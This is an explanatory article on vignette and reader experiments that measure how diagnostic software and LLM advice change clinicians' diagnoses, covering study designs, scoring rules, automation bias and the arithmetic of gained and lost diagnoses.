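# Vignette experiments on how computer and AI diagnostic suggestions change clinicians' diagnoses

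## What happens in a vignette experiment on diagnostic advice?

In a vignette experiment on diagnostic advice, clinicians diagnose prepared cases, look at a computer program's suggestions, and may then change their answers. The cases, or vignettes, are short descriptions of a patient, sometimes with scans, photographs or heart tracings. Researchers already have the correct answer for each case, called the reference diagnosis. The programs are collectively called diagnostic decision support. Since the 1990s, they have progressed from matching a patient's findings against a hand-built database of diseases, to learning to read images, and then to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions in prose, such as those behind ChatGPT. Throughout, researchers have mostly wanted to know how many wrong diagnoses the advice corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong.

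Much of the evidence on how clinicians work with AI comes from set-ups like this, and very little comes from wards. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies with at least 30 decision-makers each. Researchers ran 43 of them as surveys or in simulated settings, and two in real clinics. Images or video were used in 29 studies, written vignettes in 12 and electrocardiograms in four. An experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of medical images is usually called a reader study.

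### One session, from first answer to mark

In an invented example, a clinician reads a page about a 52-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with three days of cough, a temperature of 38.0 °C, a fast pulse and a sharp pain on the right side when she breathes in. The chest X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. Near the bottom of the page, the clinician reads that she took a thirteen-hour flight nine days ago and that her left calf aches. The reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung, although the case looks like a chest infection. A later CT scan, which the page leaves out, confirmed the embolism.

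A doctor taking part reads the page and types the diagnoses she thinks possible, most likely first: pneumonia, bronchitis, pleurisy. A ranked list like this is called a differential diagnosis, and because she gives it before seeing any advice, it is also her initial diagnosis. The program then suggests pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart failure, in that order. She rereads the case, notices the flight and the calf, and enters her final diagnosis with pulmonary embolism at the top. A marker compares both answers with the reference diagnosis.

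Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, called a consultation positive if the correct diagnosis was missing from the clinician's list before the advice and present after it. In a negative consultation, the clinician drops the correct diagnosis after the advice. For example, a clinician might correctly list a blood clot, then remove it after reading the program's good case for pneumonia. The net gain is the number of positive consultations minus the number of negative ones.

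Friedman and colleagues trained 216 internists, residents and final-year medical students on one of two diagnostic programs. Each participant then worked through nine difficult cases, first without the program and then with it. The participants entered the findings themselves, so the program's suggestions depended partly on which findings they chose to enter. In newer experiments, researchers often prepare the advice beforehand. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each, some about diagnosis and others about treatment or related matters. The physicians answered, saw an LLM-based assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and answered again.

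### Why use prepared cases at all?

In a vignette experiment, the researchers know the correct diagnosis and every doctor reads the same case. With a real patient, the true diagnosis may emerge weeks later or never, and two doctors rarely see the same patient in the same state. Researchers can also show doctors wrong advice on purpose, which would be very hard to defend if someone's treatment depended on it. However, reading a tidy written case differs from seeing a patient.

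Good cases take work to prepare. Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 summaries of difficult cases, all involving actual patients, for *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, a 1994 evaluation of commercial programs. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) drew on that set in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* to test GPT-4, the LLM then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Four physicians each read at least 50 of the cases, excluded simplistic and exceedingly rare ones, and agreed on six, the most that pilot participants could finish in an hour. They also replaced phrases that would make the diagnosis too obvious. For example, "livedo reticularis", a skin sign that points strongly to certain diseases, became a purple, red, lacy rash.

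LLMs raise a new concern that the model's training text may have included the case and its answer. Goh and colleagues could rule this out because their cases had never been published. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used published cases from a medical journal's image quiz. To check whether GPT-4 had memorized them, they gave it the opening of each description and asked it to continue. Its continuations had little resemblance to the real text. This is some reassurance, though a model might retain the answer to a case without the wording.

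### Three designs

The session with the lung clot follows a before-and-after design, in which the same clinician answers the same case twice. A major advantage of this design is that researchers can see when individual clinicians change their answers. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 pairs of answers. Those averages alone would not show that 23 answers went from right to wrong, while 110 went from wrong to right.

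A before-and-after study has no comparison group. Some doctors would have spotted the aching calf on a second reading without any advice, but their improvement would still be counted as an effect of the program. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopedic physicians to diagnose 40 cases, then diagnose them again the same day with an LLM's suggestions. They barred the physicians from looking anything up between rounds. But the physicians had still seen every case a few hours earlier, and Li and colleagues give short-term recall as a reason to interpret their result cautiously.

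Some researchers instead use a crossover design, in which each clinician reads with AI in one period and without it in another, in random order. They then have to separate the AI's effect from the clinicians' own inconsistency. In the pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI, of which 32 were less accurate than without it. Only 12 of the 32 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Ordinary variation between readings seems the most likely explanation for many of the other 20.

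To deal with the second-look problem, researchers randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the advice. Both groups see the same cases, and nobody gives an answer beforehand. Goh and colleagues let 25 physicians use GPT-4 alongside their usual references and gave another 25 only the usual references. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compares 53 participants who had AI with 44 who did not. Spitzer and colleagues split 101 radiologists between a group without advice and three groups that saw it in different formats. If the groups are large enough, the difference in their average results is a fair estimate of the effect of access to the tool.

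The difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates only the net effect of the advice. Suppose the unaided group gets 60 cases in 100 right and the aided group 65. The advice might have corrected five diagnoses and made none wrong, or corrected 20 and made 15 wrong. A hospital would feel very differently about those two tools, but it can't distinguish them from the group averages, because nobody recorded what the aided doctors would have answered on their own.

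Neither design guarantees that clinicians will see much bad advice, because a good program may be wrong on only a few cases. Some researchers therefore insert wrong suggestions on purpose (planted errors) instead of relying on those a real system produces unprompted (natural errors). Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial in which two groups of doctors would receive GPT-4o's recommendations on six vignettes, with deliberate errors in three of the six for one group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the outcome for 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Those whose advice had no planted errors averaged 84.9% on a points scale, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice had them.

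The difference measures how much the errors lowered the doctors' scores. It doesn't show whether the doctors did better with GPT-4o than without it, because every doctor in the trial had GPT-4o. Even the advice with deliberate errors would have helped on balance if an unaided group had scored 65%, but it would have done harm if that group had scored 80%. The trial also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it cannot show how much the training protected the doctors. The size of the difference also depends on choices the researchers made. It would presumably have been smaller if the advice had contained errors for one vignette instead of three, or if fewer doctors had opened the advice. Consulting it was optional, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

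Researchers can plant errors using a single group of participants and no real AI. Sánchez describes a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Jackson and colleagues count simulated advice in 12 of their 45 studies. A real tool's errors tend to fall on hard cases, where clinicians often make mistakes anyway, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the case. Researchers who plant the errors can put them on easy cases too. But a tool's own errors are a better guide to how that tool affects its users, so Spitzer and colleagues left GPT-4's mistakes unchanged.

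### How markers score the answers

A third doctor assessing the woman with the clot might initially list pneumonia, pleurisy and pulmonary embolism, in that order, then move pulmonary embolism to the top after seeing the advice. Has the advice improved his diagnosis?

Suppose a clinician has the correct diagnosis lower on his list before the advice and at the top afterwards. If the correct diagnosis can be anywhere on the list, he was right both times. If only the top choice counts, he has gone from wrong to right. On a points scale that also rewards reasoning, he has gained a point or two. All three rules are in use. Friedman and colleagues checked whether the correct diagnosis was on the list and also scored the quality of the whole list. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three adjudicators applied a top-three rule. Li and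 colleagues counted only a single primary diagnosis, partly so that they could compare physicians and LLMs directly on a yes-or-no result, and partly so that 42 people would not have to write full lists for 40 cases twice. They scored strictly, marking "dystonia" wrong when the answer was "primary hereditary dystonia".

Goh and colleagues used the most elaborate scale, a points rubric. For each case, the physician names three possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each, then the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earns one point, plus up to two points for the findings that support it and up to two for the findings against it, for a maximum of 15 across the three. The most likely diagnosis earns two points. The graders do not know which group a physician was in. Goh and colleagues wanted to measure the quality of the physician's thinking,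 but a physician can settle on the wrong disease and still score well.

The same answers can produce different findings depending on how they are marked. In the Pakistani trial, the planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 percentage points on the rubric, after statistical adjustment, and by 18.3 points when markers looked only at the top choice. Lenient marking most favors advice that comes as a list. When Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five possible diagnoses per case, the first was correct in 65% of cases and one of the five was correct in 80%, so a radiologist who copied the whole list would score much higher if a correct diagnosis anywhere on it counted. Lenient marking can also hide harm. If the program's advice leads a doctor to move the right answer from first place to fourth, her score under the list rule stays the same.

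### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and so to follow it when it is wrong. The idea comes from research on cockpits. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described work with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center on two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

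In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates used a desktop flight simulation in which they watched gauges and reported waypoints. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could fail but the instruments never would. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid's instruction contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Yet the aided students did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68. Medical researchers have since faced the same problem, that an aid can raise average performance and still cause errors that people working alone would rarely make.

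Medicine adopted the idea as its own software spread. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* cites a 2012 review of 74 papers by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, who found a "fairly robust and generic effect" across fields, including healthcare. *Black Box Warning* describes electrocardiogram machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians did not correct the false reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), Challen, Denny and colleagues applied the term to machine learning, for clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. In the lung-clot case, a doctor makes a commission error if he drops embolism because the program favors pneumonia, and an omission error if he never considers embolism because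 the program did not list it.

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Chanda and colleagues measured both in decisions where only the physician or only the assistant was right. Physicians were right and the assistant wrong in 48 decisions, and they gave up their correct answer in 17 of them. They were wrong and the assistant right in 171 decisions, and they did not accept the correction in 61 of them. Both rates are a little over a third.

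Chanda and colleagues do not call this automation bias, which they would expect to make physicians accept almost all advice, good or bad. Other researchers use the term more broadly, for any measurable harm from wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that had measured agreement with incorrect advice, under the name of "overreliance" or "automation bias". Overreliance describes what a clinician did, while automation bias is a possible reason for it. A doctor who goes back to the X-ray, thinks again about the calf, and then accepts the program's wrong suggestion has over-relied on it, but her two answers alone would not show whether she had stopped checking.

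## Did the first diagnostic programs change doctors' diagnoses for the better?

The first diagnostic programs improved doctors' diagnoses in experiments, but usually by fewer than ten cases in a hundred. Their builders wanted to help doctors who knew about a disease but didn't think of it. Myers, in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, recalls that busy practitioners often missed an unusual diagnosis even though they knew the facts that pointed to it. After serving as chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh until 1970, he took a computer scientist, Harry Pople, through dozens of cases with known diagnoses, explaining every step of his reasoning, and Pople wrote programs to imitate it.

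### How the programs turned findings into a list

INTERNIST-I, the first version that worked, has a profile of each disease that lists the findings that can occur in it. Each finding in a profile has two ratings. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests this disease over any other, and a 5 means the finding almost confirms the diagnosis. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A third rating, the import, is how much the finding needs explaining, and it does not depend on the disease. A massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5, and loss of appetite has an import of 1.

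The program turns these ratings into weights and uses them to score each disease. A disease's score rises with each finding it explains, and falls when an expected finding is absent or when the patient has an important finding that isn't in the disease's profile. In the invented case of the woman with the lung clot, her cough would add little to the score for pulmonary embolism, because so many diseases cause a cough. But if the program had already concluded that she had an inflamed, clotted vein in her leg, it would give embolism a bonus, because Myers's team had recorded that this condition can cause an embolism.

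Quick Medical Reference (QMR) took over an extended version of this knowledge base in 1985. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, in *Probabilistic diagnosis using a reformulation of the INTERNIST 1 QMR knowledge base*, call the original scoring "quasi-probabilistic". A higher score means the disease is more likely, but the score does not give its probability as a percentage.

Iliad, from the University of Utah, does estimate probabilities, starting from how common each disease is and using Bayes' theorem to revise that figure with every finding. Lincoln, Turner and colleagues (1991) explain in *Iliad Training Enhances Medical Students' Diagnostic Skills* that a purely Bayesian version was overconfident because it treated related findings as separate evidence. If fever and chills each triple the odds of a disease, a program that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by nine, although chills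 add little once you know about the fever. The Utah team therefore grouped such findings into clusters. For example, a rule determines from several chest signs whether the patient has lung consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), and consolidation then counts as a single finding in the disease profile.

DXplain, developed at Massachusetts General Hospital and in use since 1987, also relies on disease profiles. By 2012 it had more than 2,400 of them, linked to more than 4,800 findings. Isabel, a British program first built for pediatrics, instead compares the doctor's own words with written descriptions of more than 5,000 diseases, using a thesaurus to translate medical slang. It initially shows ten suggestions and doesn't rank them by probability.

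Before Isabel, users generally had to describe the patient in the program's own vocabulary. For pain in the upper right abdomen, INTERNIST-I accepted only "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT", while QMR also recognized "PAI ABD RUQ". Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, say that entering a case into such a system often took more than 15 minutes, and that the doctor then had to read through 20 to 30 possible diagnoses. They say this is partly why doctors rarely used the programs.

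### Testing the programs alone

Researchers first tested whether the programs themselves could find the correct diagnosis. In a 1994 evaluation, they entered 105 difficult cases into four commercial programs, including DXplain, Iliad and QMR, using each developer's vocabulary. Depending on the program, the list of suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, only 19% to 37% of a program's list was relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that a group of experts had considered reasonable. However, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. This was perhaps the best early evidence that a program with mediocre accuracy could still be useful to a good doctor.

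Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, analyzed the scores on the same 105 cases. They found that a program's success in listing the correct diagnosis depended on whether the disease was in its knowledge base and was unrelated to the number of diagnoses it suggested.

A program's success also seems to depend on who tests it. When one of Isabel's developers entered the key findings from 99 hypothetical cases and 100 real patients, the program's suggestions included the final diagnosis 95% of the time. In *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, a later test on other cases, Isabel found the target diagnosis in 90 of 170 (53%). Both the cases and the people entering them differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to a developer's skill with the program.

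Even a fair test of this sort would leave out the doctors, who may enter the wrong findings, miss the right suggestion among 30, or gain nothing because they had already made the diagnosis. Randolph Miller, who had worked on INTERNIST-I since the 1970s, argued that researchers should ultimately ask "whether the user plus the system is better than the unaided user".

### The 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR

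Friedman and colleagues tried to answer Miller's question at three American academic medical centers, none of which had helped develop Iliad or QMR. Each center supplied 24 faculty internists, 24 senior residents and 24 fourth-year medical students. Half of each group used Iliad and half used QMR. The researchers prepared 36 cases based on actual patients and gave each participant nine. Sibbald and colleagues later reused some of these cases to test Isabel.

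The correct diagnosis was on the participant's list in 764 cases (39.5%) before the consultation and 879 (45.4%) after it, a net gain of 115 cases (5.9 percentage points). There were 232 positive consultations (12.0% of cases), in which the participant added the correct diagnosis, and 117 negative ones (6.0%), in which the participant dropped it. Participants therefore lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. By far the most common outcome was no change in whether the list included the correct diagnosis. In about 940 of the 1,935 cases, close to half, it was missing both before and after the consultation.

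The average quality score for the lists rose from 5.7 to 6.1, a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. The gain was 0.45 standard deviations for QMR and 0.20 for Iliad. It is unclear why QMR did better. Coverage alone can't be the reason, because Iliad's knowledge base included 920 diseases and QMR's only 623.

Students gained the most. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, the report of a later trial, gives a rise from 46.4% to 50.8% for the 144 residents and faculty alone. The overall figures imply that the 72 students went from roughly 26% to 35%, about twice the improvement of their seniors. The students had more room to improve, and a program's reminder presumably helps more when someone has seen fewer patients.

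Participants in this trial spent about eight minutes on a case alone and then another 22 minutes on a second look with the program, according to Ramnarayan and colleagues. Some of the 232 gains probably came from the extra time, and some of the 117 losses might have too.

Another reason the losses are hard to interpret is that the list had room for only six diagnoses. A participant with a full list had to remove a diagnosis to add one of the program's suggestions. The diagnosis removed would sometimes have been the correct one, even though the participant may not have decided that it was wrong.

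An earlier pilot with Iliad had already suggested that most consultations would change little. In *Effects of a Decision Support System on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Users* (1996), 16 internists, residents and students each diagnosed nine cases with the definitive findings removed. Iliad listed the correct diagnosis in 38% of cases, which made it more accurate than the residents but somewhat less accurate than the experienced internists. In over 70% of cases, its output did not change the rank of the correct diagnosis on the participant's own list.

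### Later programs and easier cases

Ramnarayan and colleagues used the same before-and-after design to study Isabel, with a mix of common and unusual cases. They wrote 24 case descriptions of 150 to 200 words, based on the histories of real children in emergency departments. Seventy-six British pediatricians and medical students worked through up to 12 cases each, for a total of 751 attempts. Participants typed a summary of the case and an initial diagnosis, saw Isabel's suggestions, and could then add or delete items. Reviewing the suggestions and making changes took a median of one minute.

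Participants listed the most likely diagnosis, as judged by two consultants, in 67.5% of attempts before using Isabel and 74.7% after. There were no negative consultations. The researchers were more interested in omissions, which they counted whenever a participant left out any diagnosis the consultants thought essential for safety. Among the 52 people who finished all 12 cases, the average number of cases with an omission fell from 5.5 to 5.0.

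Second thoughts are less likely to explain the changes here than in the Iliad and QMR trial, because participants could not reread the case while looking at the suggestions, and every important diagnosis they added was on Isabel's list.

The absence of negative consultations means less than it seems to, because participants mostly kept their original diagnoses and added to them, so they had little chance of losing a correct one. Their lists grew from an average of 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the number of irrelevant diagnoses doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. After seeing Isabel's suggestions, participants added 86 important tests to their plans but also deleted 64 that they had originally chosen. Three of the study's authors later held stock options in the company that sells Isabel. The researchers' group also tried Isabel in working pediatric clinics.

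The largest improvement came from a more specialized tool. Segal, Athreya and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, tested SimulConsult, which calculates probabilities from the findings and the age at which each appears. Myers had complained that programs like his handled time badly, and timing matters in childhood joint disease because some conditions develop in hours and others over years. Twenty-six clinicians diagnosed eight real cases, first with any books or websites they liked and then with the program. With the program, they left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 15% of attempts, down from 28%. They corrected 33 errors and made seven new ones. Their lists also became shorter, so they weren't just adding suggestions.

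A general program may help less on a general ward. Rheumatologists had just added their own specialty to the SimulConsult database and checked it against a list of 46 core findings. The markers accepted a broad category, such as arthritis, in place of the exact disease. Two of the eight cases, which most clinicians initially got wrong, accounted for 18 of the 33 corrections. On the other six, clinicians corrected 15 errors and introduced six new ones. Segal also works for the company that makes the program.

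None of these experiments had a control group, but *Diagnostic accuracy in Family Medicine residents using a clinical decision support system* (Martinez-Franco and Sanchez-Mendiola, 2018) did. The study randomly assigned 87 first-year residents in Mexico City to take a 30-question diagnosis test with or without DXplain. The residents with DXplain averaged 82.4% and the others 74.1%, a difference of about two and a half questions.

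But this was a multiple-choice test. A resident with DXplain could compare its list with the printed options and choose the one that appeared on both, which is much easier than picking the right disease out of a long list with no other clue. The cases were also far easier than those in the 1999 trial, since the control group scored 74.1% without DXplain. DXplain seems to have helped, but doctors who have to think of the answer themselves may not gain eight points from it.

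### Why the gains were small

A program can correct a diagnosis only if it has the right answer when the doctor doesn't. Suppose doctors miss 60 cases in 100, about as many as in the 1999 trial, and a program has the right answer in 38, as Iliad did in the pilot. If the program did equally well on the cases doctors solved and the cases they missed, it would have the right answer in about 23 of the 60 missed cases. If 30 of its 38 right answers were on cases the doctors solved, it could help with only eight of the missed ones.

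The second situation is probably closer to the truth, because an unusual presentation makes a case hard for both the doctor and the program. If a patient lacks the typical signs of a disease, the doctor has less reason to think of it and the program has fewer signs to score. Most of these studies used cases chosen to be hard.

Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, had 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, diagnose written cases with QMR. They used three sets of eight cases, which varied in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be. The physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could offer better information, and they were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it. Irrelevant suggestions on the same list did not stop them from using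 the helpful ones. No group worked without QMR, so some of the cases where it offered better information might have been easier even without it, but the results fit the idea that the program worked as a reminder.

The gains can be much larger when the program lists the correct diagnosis first. For *Impact of a Computer-Based Diagnostic Decision Support Tool on the Differential Diagnoses*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2012) chose three cases in which DXplain did so, and entered the findings themselves. Twenty first-year residents then saw the list. One patient had ovarian cancer, with bloating and urinary symptoms that pointed toward the bowel or bladder. Only three residents had thought of ovarian cancer beforehand, and 13 more added it after seeing the list. On the other two cases, colon cancer and appendicitis, only four or five of the 20 added the diagnosis. Few could add appendicitis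 because 15 had already included it.

Feldman and colleagues developed DXplain and picked cases that suited it, so these figures are more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate of its usual effect. Even so, four residents left out ovarian cancer when it was at the top of the list in front of them.

In ordinary use the doctor also had to enter the findings, and a doctor with the wrong diagnosis in mind may enter the wrong ones. Someone who thinks the woman with the lung clot has pneumonia could type in the cough, the fever and the hazy X-ray, and leave out the flight and the aching calf. The program would then suggest pneumonia, which fits the findings it was given.

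Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, found a similar pattern among 70 residents using QMR. Each resident had two to four hours of training and two months of access to the program before diagnosing four difficult cases. The researchers had made sure that QMR, if used as well as possible, would list the correct diagnosis among its top 20 for every case. They also saved the last screen each resident looked at. Residents who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently, so those who most needed the reminder were less likely to see it. Residents also tended to stick to their first diagnoses, whatever those were.

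What they typed may not have been the cause. A resident who suspects the right disease may enter findings that support it, but he may also look the disease up in QMR and leave it on the screen. The evidence from other programs is mixed. In the Iliad pilot, the program was about as accurate for students as for experienced internists, but the pilot had only 16 users, too few to rule out a difference.

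Ramnarayan and colleagues show how five users summarized the same case, a six-week-old baby with a heart murmur, an enlarged liver, fast breathing, a cough and vomiting. One typed only "poor feeding, wt loss, tafchypneic, cardiac murmur", leaving out the liver, the cough and the vomiting. Another added two abnormal blood counts that the case did not support. Yet Isabel's suggestions did not seem to vary much between users, perhaps because its free-text descriptions of diseases covered many ways of saying the same thing.

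SimulConsult was less tolerant of user error. Segal and colleagues reviewed the seven cases in which a clinician had abandoned a correct diagnosis, and found that clinicians had left out findings, misread them, entered them without an age of onset, or added ones that were not in the case. In other instances, the clinician had rejected a diagnosis that was high on the program's list.

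## How are gained and lost diagnoses counted, and when do the gains win?

Researchers count gained and lost diagnoses by comparing each clinician's first answer to a case with the final one. Gains outnumber losses when clinicians start with enough wrong answers for the advice to correct and rarely abandon right ones. The table below gives the counts from Friedman and colleagues, who tested Iliad and QMR on difficult cases. An answer counts as right if the correct diagnosis is anywhere on the participant's list.

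| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Wrong before advice | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

In 1,586 cases (82%), the answer was right both times or wrong both times. The net gain comes entirely from the other 349.

### One loss, several percentages

The 117 lost diagnoses are 6% of all cases, the figure Friedman and colleagues reported. But participants could lose a correct diagnosis only in the 764 cases where they started with one, and they lost it in 15% of those. Similarly, the 232 gains are 12% of all cases but 20% of the 1,171 in which the first answer was wrong. A hospital that wants to know how many cases will go from right to wrong when clinicians use a program needs the 6%, while a doctor who wants to know how likely she is to drop a correct diagnosis needs the 15%.

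Accurate loss rates for the same experiment can be much further apart. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the 23 answers that went from right to wrong are 3% of all 736 decisions and 4% of the 521 in which the physician was right at first. But when the assistant was wrong, physicians gave up 35% of their right answers.

The best-known figures on automation bias in medicine use all cases as the denominator. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis built around a systematic review, Goddard (2012) calls negative consultations, in which a correct answer is changed to a wrong one after advice, the "clearest measure" of the bias. Another measure is how often people are wrong after wrong advice, but this includes some who would have been wrong anyway, such as a doctor who had already misdiagnosed a patient with pneumonia before a program suggested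 it.

Goddard found four studies with similar designs that reported negative consultations, at rates from 6% (Friedman and colleagues) to 11%. Berner and colleagues reported 21 negative consultations in 272 cases with QMR, or 8%. In the other two studies, clinicians searched for information themselves and no program suggested a diagnosis, so the losses can't all have come from following a machine's wrong advice.

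In *Do online information retrieval systems help experienced clinicians answer clinical questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) gave 75 doctors and specialist nurses eight written scenarios, each with a question such as whether a child with glue ear and normal hearing needs ear tubes. The clinicians answered, searched online for evidence, and answered again. They were right 29% of the time before searching and 50% after. Westbrook and colleagues report that 33% of the 600 answers went from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, which would imply a rise of 26 points and doesn't quite match the 21-point rise in correct answers.

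*Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?* (Lau and Coiera, 2007) gives a full table for the six of its eight scenarios that had an identifiable correct answer. Clinicians were right at first in 134 of 400 search sessions and lost the right answer in 30 of those. They were wrong at first in the other 266 and corrected their answer in 146.

The fourth study in Goddard's group, by McKibbon and colleagues, was much smaller. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that the study's 23 physicians answered 18 of 46 questions correctly before searching and 19 after. Goddard gives the loss rate as 11%, which is five answers, so six must have changed from wrong to right. The physicians spent an average of 13 minutes on each question, and the 11 changes produced a net gain of one right answer.

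| Experiment | Right at first | Lost, as a share of all answers | Lost, as a share of right first answers | Corrected, as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 3% | 4% | 51% |
| Friedman and colleagues | 39% | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| Lau and Coiera | 34% | 8% | 22% | 55% |
| McKibbon and colleagues | 39% | 11% | 28% | 21% |

Losses were a similar share of all answers in both studies, at 6% in the trial of Iliad and QMR and 8% in the search experiment. But clinicians who searched corrected more than half of their wrong answers, while those who used the diagnostic programs corrected a fifth. The studies also used different cases and questions, so this doesn't mean that a search engine works better than QMR.

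People often leave out the denominator when they repeat these figures. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, cites Goddard's review for the claim that clinicians overrode their own correct decisions for erroneous advice "between 6% to 11% of the time". The rate would be higher as a share of the times the clinicians were right, or of the times the advice was wrong, but a reader would naturally take the figure in one of those two ways.

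### Could the changes be chance?

Friedman and colleagues counted 232 gains among 349 changed answers. If the consultation had only made clinicians waver, gains and losses would have been equally likely, and the number of gains would usually have fallen within 19 of about 175.

McNemar's test, the standard test for before-and-after counts of right and wrong answers, uses this reasoning. It compares gains with losses and leaves out cases that stayed the same. The test statistic is the square of the difference between gains and losses, divided by their sum. Here that is 115² / 349, or about 38, and anything above 3.84 is statistically significant by the usual standard. For McKibbon's six gains and five losses, it is 0.09.

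A test for two separate groups would be wrong here because the same people answered the same cases twice. It would give a statistic of about 14 instead of 38 for the Iliad and QMR figures. That result would still be significant, but in a smaller experiment the wrong test could easily miss a real improvement.

McNemar's test assumes that every pair of answers is independent, which is a problem here because each participant in the trial diagnosed nine cases and about 54 participants saw each case. A persuasive wrong suggestion on one case could cause dozens of losses, which the test would count as separate evidence. Researchers can handle this with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between cases. With a net gain of 115, such a model would probably still show an overall gain, but the evidence is weaker than a statistic of 38 suggests.

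Lau and Coiera instead used their table to test whether people who answered correctly before searching were more likely to be right afterwards. They found that 78% of them were, compared with 55% of the others. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency of an earlier belief to affect how someone reads new evidence. Anchoring may be part of the explanation, but clinicians who are right at first presumably also know more about the subject and have good reason to keep their answers. The test does not show whether gains outnumber losses.

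### The break-even point

Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *g* the share of wrong answers that clinicians correct, and *h* the share of right answers that they lose. Out of all cases, a share 1 − *p* start out wrong, and clinicians correct *g* of those. A share *p* start out right, and clinicians lose *h* of those. So:

net gain = (1 − *p*)*g* − *ph*

With Friedman's figures, this is 0.605 × 0.198 − 0.395 × 0.153, or about 0.059, the same 5.9% as before.

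As clinicians get better, they have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. Gains and losses are equal when (1 − *p*)*g* = *ph*, which gives:

break-even *p* = *g* / (*g* + *h*)

For Iliad and QMR, the break-even point is 0.198 / 0.351, or about 56%. If *g* and *h* stayed fixed, the programs would raise accuracy in a group that began with fewer than 56% of its diagnoses right and lower it in a group that began with more.

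The same trial allows a rough check of this formula, because students and more senior doctors had different initial accuracy. If the rates of gaining and losing correct diagnoses were fixed, students, who began at about 26% correct, should have gained 11 percentage points, and residents and faculty, who began at 46%, should have gained 3.5. Students gained about 9 points, and residents and faculty gained 4.4. The formula correctly predicts that students would gain more, but it slightly overestimates their gain and slightly underestimates that of residents and faculty.

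Westbrook's professional groups also fit the general pattern. Before searching, family practitioners were right 41% of the time, hospital doctors 35% and nurse consultants 17%. After searching, the groups did not differ significantly. At the rates in Lau and Coiera's table, a 24-point gap like the one between family practitioners and nurse consultants would shrink to about five points, because the weaker group has many more wrong answers to correct.

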